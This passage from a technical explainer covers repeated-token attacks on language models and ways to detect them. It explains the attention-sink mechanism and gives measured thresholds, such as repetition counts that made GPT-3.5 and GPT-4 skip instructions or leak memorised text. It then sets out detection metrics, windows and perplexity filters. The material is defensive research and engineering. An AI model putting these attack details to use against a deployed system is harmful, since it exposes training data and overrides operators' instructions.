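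The team tested whether the sink neurons cause the enlarged hidden states by setting the neurons' output to zero, a method known as ablation. In LLaMA-2, ablation made the hidden states much smaller, both for several tokens repeated 1,200 times and for the start marker. The results were similar in the other three models. Because the researchers changed only these neurons, the experiment is good evidence that the neurons cause the enlargement. It doesn't show how much of the change in a model's replies they account for.

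The team's patch keeps the ordinary sink at the start of the text, which models appear to need. Switching the neurons off would remove it. While the model processes a prompt, the patch takes the sink neuron's value at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and copies it to every later position. It uses the same value for each generated token, so only the first token can activate the neuron.

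The team ran three of the models on five standard multiple-choice tests before and after the patch. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
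| ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA-2, but Mistral did slightly worse on all five tests, and there are no results for Llama 3. The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is a few example replies, with no success rate. They also acknowledge that the patch doesn't fully remove the weakness, which comes from causal masking itself. Only someone who runs the model can install the patch.

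Some inputs with no exact repeats activate the same sink neurons, so a filter that counts only identical tokens will miss them. Yona and colleagues give this as a reason to correct the model itself. They did not measure how often such inputs lead to leaks.

### What the explanation leaves open

Not every repeated token creates a sink. In LLaMA-2, long runs of "Another", "bit" or "dust" created none, and the researchers don't know why. The sink neurons appeared in all four models, but the way the first layer marks a token was specific to LLaMA-2. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Google's Gemini models still diverged in 2025, but there is no public information on whether they have similar neurons.

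The team says it does not know how sinks lead to leaked training text. The document-marker hypothesis suggests an explanation, since a model that starts a new document will produce the sort of text it learned from. But the LLaMA models also came to treat repeats as a beginning, and they seldom reproduced memorised passages. Nasr and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same documents many times, which is known to increase memorisation. If so, false sinks might explain why the model breaks from the conversation, and its training history might explain what it produces afterwards.

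Repeated phrases are harder to explain because the convergence result covers only runs of one token. In a run of two alternating tokens, attention averages two different values, and the mixture need not resemble either token. This is consistent with the stability of longer words in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it does not explain how Breitenbach and Wood later obtained memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two-token phrases. A different mechanism may have caused this, or the same one in a form the theorem does not cover.

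*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) supports the account of how the first token gets its mark. The researchers changed five models so that the sixteenth token of an ordinary text could draw information only from itself. They counted the heads in which this token received more than 30% of the attention on average. The share of such heads rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2 and from zero to 51% in Qwen2, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. Making the change in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect, so the mark seems to originate early in the network.

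The same researchers also tested runs of a single token in 64-token texts without a start marker. When all 64 tokens were identical, Llama-3.2-3B developed very large hidden states at every position. When the second or third token was different, the large values appeared before it and subsided after it. Llama-2 and Qwen2 showed the same pattern. The effect was weaker in Mistral and weaker still in Pythia, where it also depended on the words.

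Real prompts aren't safe from this effect, even though instructions always come before the customer's text. The convergence result suggests that a different token interrupts the effect by adding its own value to the average, but that a long enough run makes this contribution too small to matter. Kiya and colleagues used runs of at most 256 tokens, so their experiments don't test the counts of 450 to 4,000 that Yona and colleagues reported.

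It is less certain that a large hidden state attracts the attention. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2 the first token's hidden state and the attention it receives both jump at the same early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the large values emerge abruptly within one layer. But in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed that large hidden states and high attention occur together largely because of a common design choice about where a model rescales its hidden states. When they removed that choice, the two no longer occurred together. The chain from neuron to hidden state to attention may therefore hold for the models that Yona and colleagues studied but not for models built differently.

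Some developers are trying to reduce sinks, mainly because very large values make it harder to store a model's numbers in fewer bits. Kiya and colleagues mention OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as examples. If false sinks cause divergence, models with weaker sinks should diverge less often when one token is repeated. A developer who uses such a model can test this by prompting it with several different words, each repeated a few thousand times.

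### Errors and loops with other causes

Attention sinks probably do not explain all the mistakes that current models make with repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other leading models often failed to copy a string exactly, even though it fitted easily into their context windows. For one test, the researchers repeated a block of four to ten symbols to make a 1,000-symbol string, then changed some symbols at random. All three models in this test copied less accurately when more blocks were intact.

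Wen and colleagues suggest that a model can copy text in two ways. It can work out its position in the original, or it can search the original for the last few symbols it wrote and continue with whatever comes next. The search works well in varied text, but in repetitive text it finds several matches, and the model may pick the wrong one. Small models the team trained showed signs of both methods, but this explanation remains a conjecture for the commercial models. It could also account for some of the copying errors in Chroma's tests.

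This problem is relevant to ordinary business documents. Wen and colleagues also asked the models to convert lists of measurements, many of them from regular waves, into a format for plotting, and the models made errors there too. These tests did not look for lost instructions or leaked training text. A long table of almost identical bookings might cause similar errors for the airline, although it contains no run of a single token.

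Degenerate repetition, in which a model repeats itself until something stops it, is nearly the opposite of divergence and has further causes of its own. Hiraoka and Inui (*Repetition Neurons*, 2024) found neurons in four small models that became more active as a repetition continued. Switching them off reduced the number of repetitive outputs by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so other mechanisms must sustain most of these loops.

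In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of getting a model to repeat the same passage. They first gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and had it choose the likeliest token at every step. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then wrote prompts that already contained the looping passage twice, which led the model to repeat it again. With these prompts, the model produced the same output but was less certain of its first repeats, and different attention heads contributed. The researchers also tried a common remedy for loops, letting the model choose less likely tokens. After an ordinary prompt, the model often switched to repeating something else, but after a prompt with several copies of the passage, it mostly kept repeating that passage.

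In both cases, each repetition made the next more likely. This is compatible with the sudden drop that Nasr and colleagues measured, because Mahaut and Franzon studied loops of more than one token, and words of two or three tokens also remained stable in the earlier measurement. Both kinds of failure can occur in a single exchange. In the Dropbox test with "dog", GPT-3.5 skipped a question and then fell into a loop.

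## Measuring repetition in a prompt

A program can measure repetition with simple counts. Unlike perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, these counts need no second model. At each point where text enters the prompt, the program cleans up a copy, splits it into tokens and computes several measures, because each one misses some kinds of repetition. For example, a counter that catches three thousand copies of "ticket" misses a two-token phrase repeated just as often, and a score for a whole document barely changes when a short repetitive passage appears in it.

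### Where to check

Besides the template, the policy and the customer's question, a more capable chatbot's prompt might include earlier messages, passages retrieved from the company's files, and results from tools such as a booking lookup. The best time to check each piece is just before the application adds it to the prompt, while the program still has a record of where the text came from. The team can then accept a repetitive fare table from its own database but question the same table in a customer's message.

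Checking each part of a prompt separately is also more sensitive than checking the whole prompt at once. Three hundred copies of "ticket" make up nearly all of a customer's question, but only 6% of a prompt that also contains 600 tokens of template and 4,000 tokens of policy.

Retrieved documents need two checks. The first can run when the team adds a document to the search index, which catches a badly converted PDF before a customer's question retrieves it. The second has to run after the search step has picked its passages, because many systems cut documents into overlapping passages, and two adjacent ones can put the same sentences into the prompt twice. Tool results also need to be checked together, since an error message that looks harmless on its own may appear forty times in the agent's accumulated history.

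The application should also check the assembled prompt, because a customer could put half of a run of repeated text in the name field and half in the question, or spread it over many short messages. The template may add repetition too, such as a standard heading before each retrieved passage. Developers can measure how much it adds by checking the template with its slots empty.

Dropbox places its checks in the same position. McMillin, Wood and colleagues (2024) explain in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* that each prompt passes through one or more security checks before it reaches the model, and that a separate check examines the reply. Lakera Guard is a commercial product that scores prompts for injection attempts. Speed was a major concern for Dropbox's product teams, and many of their prompts exceed 8,000 characters. Many of the available tools performed well on prompts under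 800 tokens but much worse on those over 4,000. Counting repeats takes less computation, because the work for most of the measures below grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt.

### Cleaning up a copy

The program should normalise a copy of the text and pass the original to the model, since a Unicode conversion such as NFKC can damage the content.

A reasonable order is to apply NFKC, delete invisible characters such as the zero-width space, and replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space. Without the second step, a customer could insert an invisible character into every other "ticket" and halve the apparent repetition. Lowercasing the text also merges "Ticket" and "TICKET", which are different tokens.

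However, the whitespace step can remove the repetition the program is meant to detect. The Dropbox engineers made GPT-3.5 skip a question by inserting 350 carriage returns, which this step would reduce to one space. The program should therefore measure both the original prompt, because that is what the model will process, and the cleaned copy, because cleaning exposes repetition hidden by small variations. It should keep the more suspicious result.

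Repeated lines that differ only in their digits require a stronger step. A log may contain the line "Payment failed at 14:02:11" hundreds of times with a different time in each. Replacing every digit with the same symbol makes those lines identical, but it also makes the rows of a fare table identical, even though they hold different information. If developers use this step at all, they should report its result separately.

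Careless normalisation also creates false alarms. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compared a detector of repetitive model outputs with human judgements. Four of the detector's five false alarms came from lines that were empty after normalisation, which it misclassified as a list repeating one entry. A program can avoid this by discarding empty lines before counting. McMillin and colleagues traced some false positives at Dropbox to the opposite fault, poor cleaning of user input, and passed them back to the product teams to fix.

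### Characters and tokens

The program should count tokens with the target model's own tokenizer, as a length cap does, because counting characters is a poor substitute. Breitenbach and Wood give the example of "accomplishment", which cl100k_base (the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) encodes as one token after a space and three without it. Repeating the word with spaces in between produces the same single token repeated. With line breaks, the repeating unit is four tokens, one for the break and three for the word. A program that counts words would give the same result for both prompts.

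Dropbox's *llm-security* (2023), a public repository of test scripts and results, contains more extreme cases. Dropbox engineers tested 926 short character sequences to find how many copies of each made a model skip the first of two questions. In the GPT-4 tests, 3,968 copies of the four typed characters `\x0f` took fewer than 2,000 tokens, or about half a token per copy. The sequence `\xe2`, also four characters, took two tokens per copy.

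When a provider does not publish its tokenizer, a developer can use one from an open model, because text that repeats exactly usually becomes a repeating token sequence in any tokenizer. The length of the repeating unit may differ between tokenizers, so the program has to check for repeating units of several lengths, not only runs of a single token.

### Five measures

In the formulas below, N is the number of tokens in the text and xᵢ is the token at position i.

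The simplest measure is the longest run, the largest number of identical tokens in a row. A program can find it in one pass with almost no memory. In the airline's example, it is about 3,000. If a prompt only repeats a phrase of two different tokens, the same token never appears twice in a row, so the longest run is 1 however often the phrase repeats.

Token entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over different values. If pₜ is the share of positions that hold token t, the entropy in bits is

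H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Entropy is 0 when all N tokens are the same and log₂ N when they are all different. Computing it takes one pass and a table of counts. Entropy ignores order, so a paragraph pasted ten times has the same entropy as one copy, because each token's share of the total has not changed. The maximum entropy also depends on length. A question of 16 tokens can't have more than 4 bits, so a short harmless prompt may score lower than a long repetitive one.

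The distinct n-gram ratio does take order into account, at least over short distances. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and a text of N tokens has N − n + 1 of them. If Uₙ of these are different from each other, the ratio is

Dₙ = Uₙ ÷ (N − n + 1)

A value of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. The program stores each n-gram in a set, so memory use grows with the length of the text, but it still needs only one pass. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine three of these ratios into one score:

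r = 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄

Higher values of r mean more repetition. The study computed r for replies to short prompts of random tokens, and the median was 0.02 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.12 for Qwen3-14B and 0.28 for GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers searched for prompts that caused severe repetition in the same models, the medians rose to between 0.97 and 1. These scores are for replies, some of them very short, so they are only a rough guide to how repetitive messages from an airline's customers would be.

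The combined score, r, rises quickly toward its maximum of 1, so it barely distinguishes moderate repetition from extreme repetition. Eshra and colleagues counted a reply as degenerate repetition when r was at least 0.99. If a text consists of five copies of one paragraph, each ratio is about 0.2 and r is 1 − 0.008, or 0.992. A complaint that a customer accidentally pastes five times would therefore exceed the threshold, as would one word repeated thousands of times. The ratios also fall as ordinary text gets longer, because common word pairs such as "of the" recur.

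The match rate at lag k compares each token with the one k positions later:

Mₖ = (number of positions i where xᵢ = xᵢ₊ₖ) ÷ (N − k)

If a text is one unit of k tokens repeated throughout, the match rate at lag k, Mₖ, is 1. The smallest lag with a rate near 1 is therefore the length of the repeated unit, which none of the other measures gives. Ordinary text has a low rate at every lag. If "the" and the comma each made up 5% of the tokens in a text with no other pattern, their chance matches would add 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.5%, to the rate at each lag.

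A program has to repeat this comparison for every lag it considers. Checking lags from 1 to 64 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 640,000 token comparisons, which a computer can do in a few milliseconds with an array library. This method misses repeat units longer than the largest lag and copies at irregular distances.

*Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026), a study of models that caption images, uses the rate at lag 1 under the name Adjacent Repetition Rate. That measure is enough when a model repeats a single token, but not for prompts in general. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) varied the maximum distance in its method for analysing loops. For one type of attack, the method located the repetition in a different layer of the model with a limit of one token than with any larger limit. The study attributes this to repeated units that the tokenizer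 had split into several tokens, and recommends a small limit above one.

A compression program, finally, can measure repetition without any tokenizer:

C = size in bytes before compression ÷ size in bytes after compression

DEFLATE, the compression method used in zip and gzip files, replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. A few pages of English prose typically have a compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) between 2 and 3, while three thousand copies of "ticket" exceed 100. DEFLATE can detect repeat units of any length up to its memory limit of about 32,000 bytes, so it would recognise a second copy of a 30,000-character contract but not of a 40,000-character one. Very short texts hardly compress at all. Structured data such as JSON compresses well without being suspicious, and so does text in Cyrillic or Hindi script, where each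 letter takes several bytes.

### A worked example

Breitenbach and Wood obtained memorised text from GPT-3.5 with prompts that repeated a two-token phrase. One prompt repeated " jq_THREADS" 2,048 times. The cl100k_base tokenizer splits this phrase into " jq" and "_THREADS", so the prompt has 4,096 tokens.

No token follows itself, so the longest run is 1. Each of the two tokens fills half the positions, so the entropy is 1 bit. The prompt has 4,095 pairs of consecutive tokens, but only two are distinct, " jq" followed by "_THREADS" and the reverse. D₂ is therefore 2/4,095, or about 0.0005. D₃ and D₄ are just as small, which makes r practically 1. No comparisons match at lag 1, but all 4,094 match at lag 2, so M₂ is 1.

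A counter that looked only for runs of one token would have let this prompt through, as OpenAI's filter did at first.

The table compares this prompt with two others. One repeats a single token 3,000 times. The other is a 300-token notice pasted ten times, with no pair of tokens occurring twice within a copy. The compression ratios are estimates.

| Measure | One token, 3,000 times | Two-token phrase, 2,048 times | 300-token notice, 10 times |
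|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 3,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Token entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit | Same as for one copy |
| D₂ | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| r = 1 − D₂·D₃·D₄ | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.999 |
| Match rate at lag 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match rate at lag 2 | 1 | 1 | Near 0 |
| Match rate at lag 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compression ratio | Over 100 | Over 100 | About 15 |

All three prompts have an unusual D₂ and compression ratio, but the match rates are much better for distinguishing a pasted notice from an attack. Entropy may be useful as a quick first test, but it adds the least, because any prompt with very low entropy and more than a few dozen tokens will also have a very low D₂.

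### Short passages in long documents

In these examples, repetition fills the whole text. Suppose instead that a customer uploads a document of 10,000 tokens, of which 200 are copies of the two-token phrase, and that D₂ for the rest is 0.90. The other 9,800 tokens contribute about 8,820 different pairs and the repetitive passage adds two. The document has 9,999 pairs in total, so its D₂ is

(8,820 + 2) ÷ 9,999 ≈ 0.88

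A drop from 0.90 to 0.88 is well within the normal variation between documents, so no sensible cut-off would catch it. The combined score r is only slightly better at detecting the change, rising from 0.14 to 0.19 if D₃ and D₄ are normally 0.97 and 0.99. The match rate at lag 2 rises by only about two percentage points.

For the 200 repetitive tokens alone, D₂ is 0.01, because their 199 pairs include only two distinct ones. The passage could be anywhere in the prompt, so the program has to calculate D₂ for every stretch of a fixed length, called a sliding window. The table shows how D₂ depends on the window's length when the window contains the entire passage and the surrounding text still has a D₂ of 0.90.

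| Window length in tokens | D₂ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (whole document) | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.01 |

Sliding windows require little computation, even if they move only one token at a time. At each step one n-gram leaves the window and another enters, so the program updates two counts instead of recounting the whole window. It should record the lowest D₂ it finds and where that window begins, so a reviewer can go straight to the passage. Windows of equal length also make a long contract comparable with a short e-mail, since D₂ no longer falls just because a text is longer.

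There is a way to find exact repeats without a window. For each lag k, a program can record the longest unbroken series of matches:

```python
def longest_streak(tokens, k):
    best = streak = 0
    for i in range(len(tokens) - k):
        if tokens[i] == tokens[i + k]:
            streak += 1
        else:
            streak = 0
        best = max(best, streak)
    return best
```

A series of L matches at lag k means that a unit of k tokens occurs about L/k + 1 times in a row. For " jq_THREADS", the series at lag 2 has 4,094 matches, which gives 2,048 copies. With k = 1, the function finds the longest run of one token, so it can replace the separate run counter. The surrounding text does not affect the result, so the 200 repetitive tokens in the long document give 198 matches at lag 2, as they would alone.

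However, a single different token ends the series. If someone inserts a different word after every 30 copies of "ticket", the function reports at most 30 copies. A window of 124 tokens holds four such groups with their inserted words, and only 8 of its 123 pairs are distinct, so D₂ is 0.07. The two methods complement each other because the longest series gives a count of copies that is easy to explain, and the windows can detect repetition even when other words interrupt it.

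### Choosing a window size

The window should be no longer than the shortest repetitive passage that can disturb the model. Dropbox's engineers measured such lengths for 2023 models, using a binary search to find the smallest number of copies of a sequence that made a model skip the first question. For GPT-3.5, the lowest figure was 124 copies, for instance of the letter "I" with a space before it. For GPT-4 with an 8,000-token context window, the lowest figures were 1,728 copies of a two-token sequence and 1,984 copies of a single token. The figures changed little when the engineers tried other questions.

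A window of 128 tokens would therefore have suited GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, a window of 1,000 would have been short enough and would have flagged fewer harmless passages. These numbers do not apply to current models, but developers can easily repeat the search on any model they can send prompts to. It takes about a dozen queries per sequence, plus some repetitions because replies vary. The search measures only lost instructions. A developer who is more worried about slow service needs a much longer window, since a passage of a hundred tokens adds little delay.

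A window must be long enough to contain at least two copies of the repeat unit, and preferably several, to show any repetition. The 300-token notice in the earlier example repeats ten times, but every 128-token window in it has a D₂ of 1. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) detects loops in model outputs by looking for a ten-token sequence that occurs three times at equal distances within the last 100 tokens. Because all three occurrences have to fit, this rule too can only find short repeat units, up to about 45 tokens. Requiring equal distances separates a loop from a product name or stock phrase that recurs irregularly, but the rule would miss copies of slightly different length.

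Small windows also cause more false alarms. A 10,000-token document holds 78 separate windows of 128 tokens. If one ordinary window in a thousand falls below the cut-off, and the windows are independent, about 7.5% of harmless documents this long will contain at least one. A row of dashes or a column of "yes" and "no" can fill a 32-token window but would take up only a quarter of a 128-token window. The check also needs a minimum prompt length, or it will flag "no no no no" as an anomaly.

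One window size is rarely enough. For the airline, a sensible start would be to measure D₂ in windows of 128 and about 1,000 tokens, D₂ over the whole prompt, and the longest series of matches for lags from 1 to 64. D₂ over the whole prompt detects a long document pasted twice, however far apart the copies are. The right cut-off for each measure depends on what the airline's customers normally send.

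### Published detectors and training filters

In March 2024 Breitenbach and Wood announced that Dropbox planned to release its internal detector of repeated tokens, with support for LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. Dropbox does not seem to have released it. In August 2025 the public description of the company's repository still covered only attack scripts, and the repository had last changed in May 2024. None of the articles that Dropbox had listed under its "LLM" tag by then has a title announcing the detector. The company had meanwhile adopted Lakera Guard and, according to McMillin and colleagues, shared its research on repeated tokens with Lakera. How Lakera uses that research is not public.

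In its repository, Dropbox warns that a check for particular sequences may miss many attacks, because different sequences affect different models. It suggests statistics on single characters and pairs of characters as a more reliable signal. These would catch most crude repetition and need no tokenizer. But they have the same weakness as token entropy. They ignore order beyond two characters, so pasting a long passage many times hardly changes them. Dropbox also made this suggestion before it found that tokens, not characters, cause the effect.

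garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses, has a detector that cites Dropbox's repository. It examines the model's reply, not the prompt. It reports a problem if the reply is longer than 2,000 characters, contains citations that look invented, or contains a stretch of 10 to 100 characters at least three times in a row. Only the last of these rules could be useful for prompts, and a line of thirty dashes would already trigger it.

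Developers of language models have more experience with repetition filters because they use them to clean training data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in the Mellum 2 model's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors, to text with very little variety. In some of it, a single token filled the entire context. The report also describes long documents that became several identical pieces when the training software split them every 8,192 tokens. A program that checks windows of a few hundred tokens would miss repetition over such distances unless it also compared whole pieces with each other.

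*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes removing every training document in which an n-gram of 1 to 13 tokens occurred 32 or more times in a row. The developers also had the training software detect such sequences as it loaded the data and ignore them when it calculated the loss. This clearly reduced spikes during training but didn't eliminate them. The same sequence could cause a spike in one training order and none after the developers shuffled the data.

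The function above makes it easy to apply the OLMo rule to prompts. For each k from 1 to 13, the program flags the prompt if the longest series of matches is at least 31 × k. This would catch both "ticket" and " jq_THREADS", and it would flag a prompt at 32 copies, about a quarter of the 124 that affected GPT-3.5. It would miss the 300-token notice, whose repeat unit is far too long. The limit of 32 copies was also meant for filtering training data. Discarding a harmless document matters little to developers with trillions of tokens, but an airline may lose a customer if it rejects a harmless question.

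### Measured error rates

The most informative test of repetition detectors used model outputs. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, reviewers judged 81 outputs without knowing the detectors' results, and the majority judged 44 repetitive and 37 not. The study's own detector looked for repeated units of up to 40 tokens and for lists with at least four identical entries in a row. The study compared it with a detector called Antidoom.

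| Detector | Repetitive outputs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own | 36 of 44 (82%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Antidoom | 26 of 44 (59%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |

All eight outputs that the study's own detector missed contained long repeated blocks. Some blocks exceeded the 40-token limit, and others varied from copy to copy. Antidoom missed six long blocks and twelve repetitive lists. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same long row of separator characters, which the reviewers had classed as a different kind of fault. A prompt check would probably struggle with the same cases, since long blocks, small variations and separator lines are all common in business documents. The researchers chose the outputs partly by their detector's results, so that flagged and unflagged outputs were both well represented. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer repetitive texts, so the study's percentages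 do not apply to it.

Longer n-grams miss more repetition when the copies vary. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested a filter on 50 outputs from models stuck in long loops. The filter flags a text if any n-gram occurs more than five times. It caught 68% of the outputs with n = 3, 48% with n = 5 and 36% with n = 7, because a longer sequence is more likely to include a word that changes between copies. Shorter n-grams are more likely to flag normal text. A contract, for example, may well contain "of the agreement" more than five times.

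The share of texts that count as repetitive depends on the definition of repetition. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that 46% of one model's answers contained a repeated sequence of eight tokens. Under a stricter criterion, requiring loops or whole repeated sentences, the rate was 4% to 6%. According to the paper, the two figures should not be compared directly, but the gap is large enough to show that a detection rate means little without its definition of repetition.

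No comparable error rates for repetitive prompts seem to be public. Those published for general prompt filters usually cover other attacks. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026) describes a filter that detected 83% of hostile prompts on average and flagged 5% of 400 harmless ones. It combines eight features, including signs of urgency, role-playing and disguised text, but none of them measures repetition. The word "ticket" repeated many times contains no urgent language or disguised text, so the 83% figure doesn't show whether the filter would detect it.

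## Detecting anomalous prompts with a second model or the model's own activations

Besides counting tokens and n-grams, developers can use a language model to judge a prompt in four main ways. Perplexity filters measure how well a model predicts the text, and embedding detectors measure how far the text is from a service's normal traffic. Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples, and activation monitors examine the model's internal numbers as it processes the prompt. Researchers designed most of these detectors to stop hostile instructions, so the published detection rates are weak evidence of how well they catch repetition. The usual perplexity filter even rates three thousand copies of "ticket" as exceptionally normal, because repeated text is easy to predict.

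### Perplexity

If pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the token at position i, and N is the number of tokens, the perplexity of the text is

P = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token. Its minimum is 1, when the model predicts every token with certainty. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Text made of random characters can have a perplexity in the thousands.

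After a few copies of "ticket", most models assign a high probability to another. If that probability is 0.99 for each further copy, the mean negative log-probability is about 0.01 and the perplexity is about 1.01. Repetition can therefore lower perplexity, a problem that researchers who use perplexity to judge writing quality have run into repeatedly. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating only the last token of a text improved its score. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives the likely reason, which is that once a token has appeared 20 times, a model may well assign a high probability to 20 more copies. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found that model outputs that had fallen into a loop also had surprisingly low perplexity.

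Perplexity filters for prompts date from 2023. Researchers had shown that an automated search could find strings of gibberish that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. These strings have very high perplexity, so Jain and colleagues, and separately Alon and Kamfonas, studied filters that reject prompts whose perplexity exceeds a limit. Attackers then turned to prompts with low perplexity, and the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this change to the filters.

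Later evaluations confirm that the filters catch little besides gibberish. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false positives, because code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports on a filter run at five thresholds on 3,000 records from tests with fluent jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. The filter flagged none of the records, although 346 of the jailbreaks had succeeded.

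Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared 1,012 attacks with 1,012 harmless prompts on each of six models. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity over the whole prompt had an AUC of only 0.46 to 0.51, because they had selected harmless prompts with the same range of perplexities as the fluent attacks. Calculating perplexity in short windows and using the highest value raised the AUC to between 0.77 and 0.91. The highest value is unsuitable for detecting repetition, however, because a repetitive passage produces the lowest.

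### A lower limit

To catch repetition, a perplexity filter needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. A short calculation shows where the limit might go. Suppose a text has perplexity P and someone pastes it c times. If the model predicts every copy after the first almost perfectly, the extra copies add almost nothing to the sum in the formula but multiply N by c. The perplexity therefore falls to about

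P^(1/c)

Measurements roughly agree with this. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that duplicating each hostile document once reduced their average perplexity from 154.1 to 14.4, close to the formula's 12.4 and below the 46.6 of normal documents.

A paragraph with a perplexity of 20 would score about 4.5 if pasted twice, 2.1 if pasted four times and 1.8 if pasted five times. A filter that flags prompts with a perplexity below 2 would catch five copies but not four. It would also flag any long run of one token or phrase that the model predicts well.

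A lower limit on perplexity can also reject good text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity on hostile passages planted among the documents that a chatbot searches for answers. The AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two collections of general questions. On financial texts it was 0.197, because the hostile passages read more smoothly than the genuine ones, with a mean perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1. Reversing the filter to reject low values would, according to the paper, penalise the most reliable legitimate passages.

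This objection is strong against a perplexity limit near 11 but much weaker against one near 2, because ordinary prose seldom scores that low. Some harmless texts do, such as a common software licence that the model has memorised and can predict nearly word for word, although nothing in it repeats. Source code and machine-written logs can also be very predictable. When perplexity is very low, a developer should therefore check the distinct n-gram ratio before concluding that the text is repetitive.

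A long run of one token can also pass a filter that has both an upper and a lower perplexity limit. The figure of 1.01 holds only if the scoring model keeps predicting the repeated token, and some models stop, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did after about 250 copies in the test by Nasr and colleagues. If a model predicts the first 250 copies in a run of 500 with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.001, the two halves have perplexities of 1.1 and 1,000, but the whole run has a perplexity of 33, which looks like ordinary text.

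Calculating perplexity in windows solves this problem if the program records both the lowest and the highest value. As with n-grams, the windows have to be longer than the repeat unit, and they also expose short passages that barely change the perplexity of a long document. For example, 200 predictable tokens would lower the perplexity of a 10,000-token document only from 20 to about 19.

Perplexity's main advantage over simple counts is detecting copies that vary. In a log whose lines differ only in the time, a model predicts everything except a few digits, so the program doesn't have to replace the digits first. For exact repetition, perplexity adds almost nothing, since it is closely related to the compression ratio. An ideal compressor using the model's predictions could shrink the text to a length equal to the sum of the negative log-probabilities.

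A company that runs its own model can get the probabilities of a prompt's tokens from the processing that the prompt needs anyway. A company that rents its model usually can't get these probabilities, so it has to run a second, smaller model. GPT-2, an old model that researchers still use for this purpose, accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a program has to split longer prompts. A second model may also assign different probabilities to repeated text than the model that answers the prompt.

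### Changes in uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a detector that examines the prompt token by token. At each position, it calculates the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is high when many tokens seem possible and low when the model is nearly certain. The median entropy over the application's fixed instructions serves as the baseline. The detector subtracts the baseline from each value and divides by a measure of normal variation, which gives a standardised score Zₜ at token t. It then keeps a running total:

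Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The term k is a small allowance, set to zero in the main tests. The total fluctuates near zero on ordinary text, while a long stretch of unusual uncertainty pushes it past a threshold. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, matching or beating the best windowed perplexity on five of the six models. It also located the hostile text more accurately. On LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of its alarms were inside that text, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity.

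The formula responds only to rising uncertainty. During a run of "ticket" that the model predicts well, Zₜ is negative and the total stays at zero, so the detector should give no alarm. A second total with the sign of Zₜ reversed would grow throughout the run, reaching 200 if Zₜ were −2 for a hundred tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test this version, which might also respond to ordinary tables and boilerplate.

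### Distance from normal traffic

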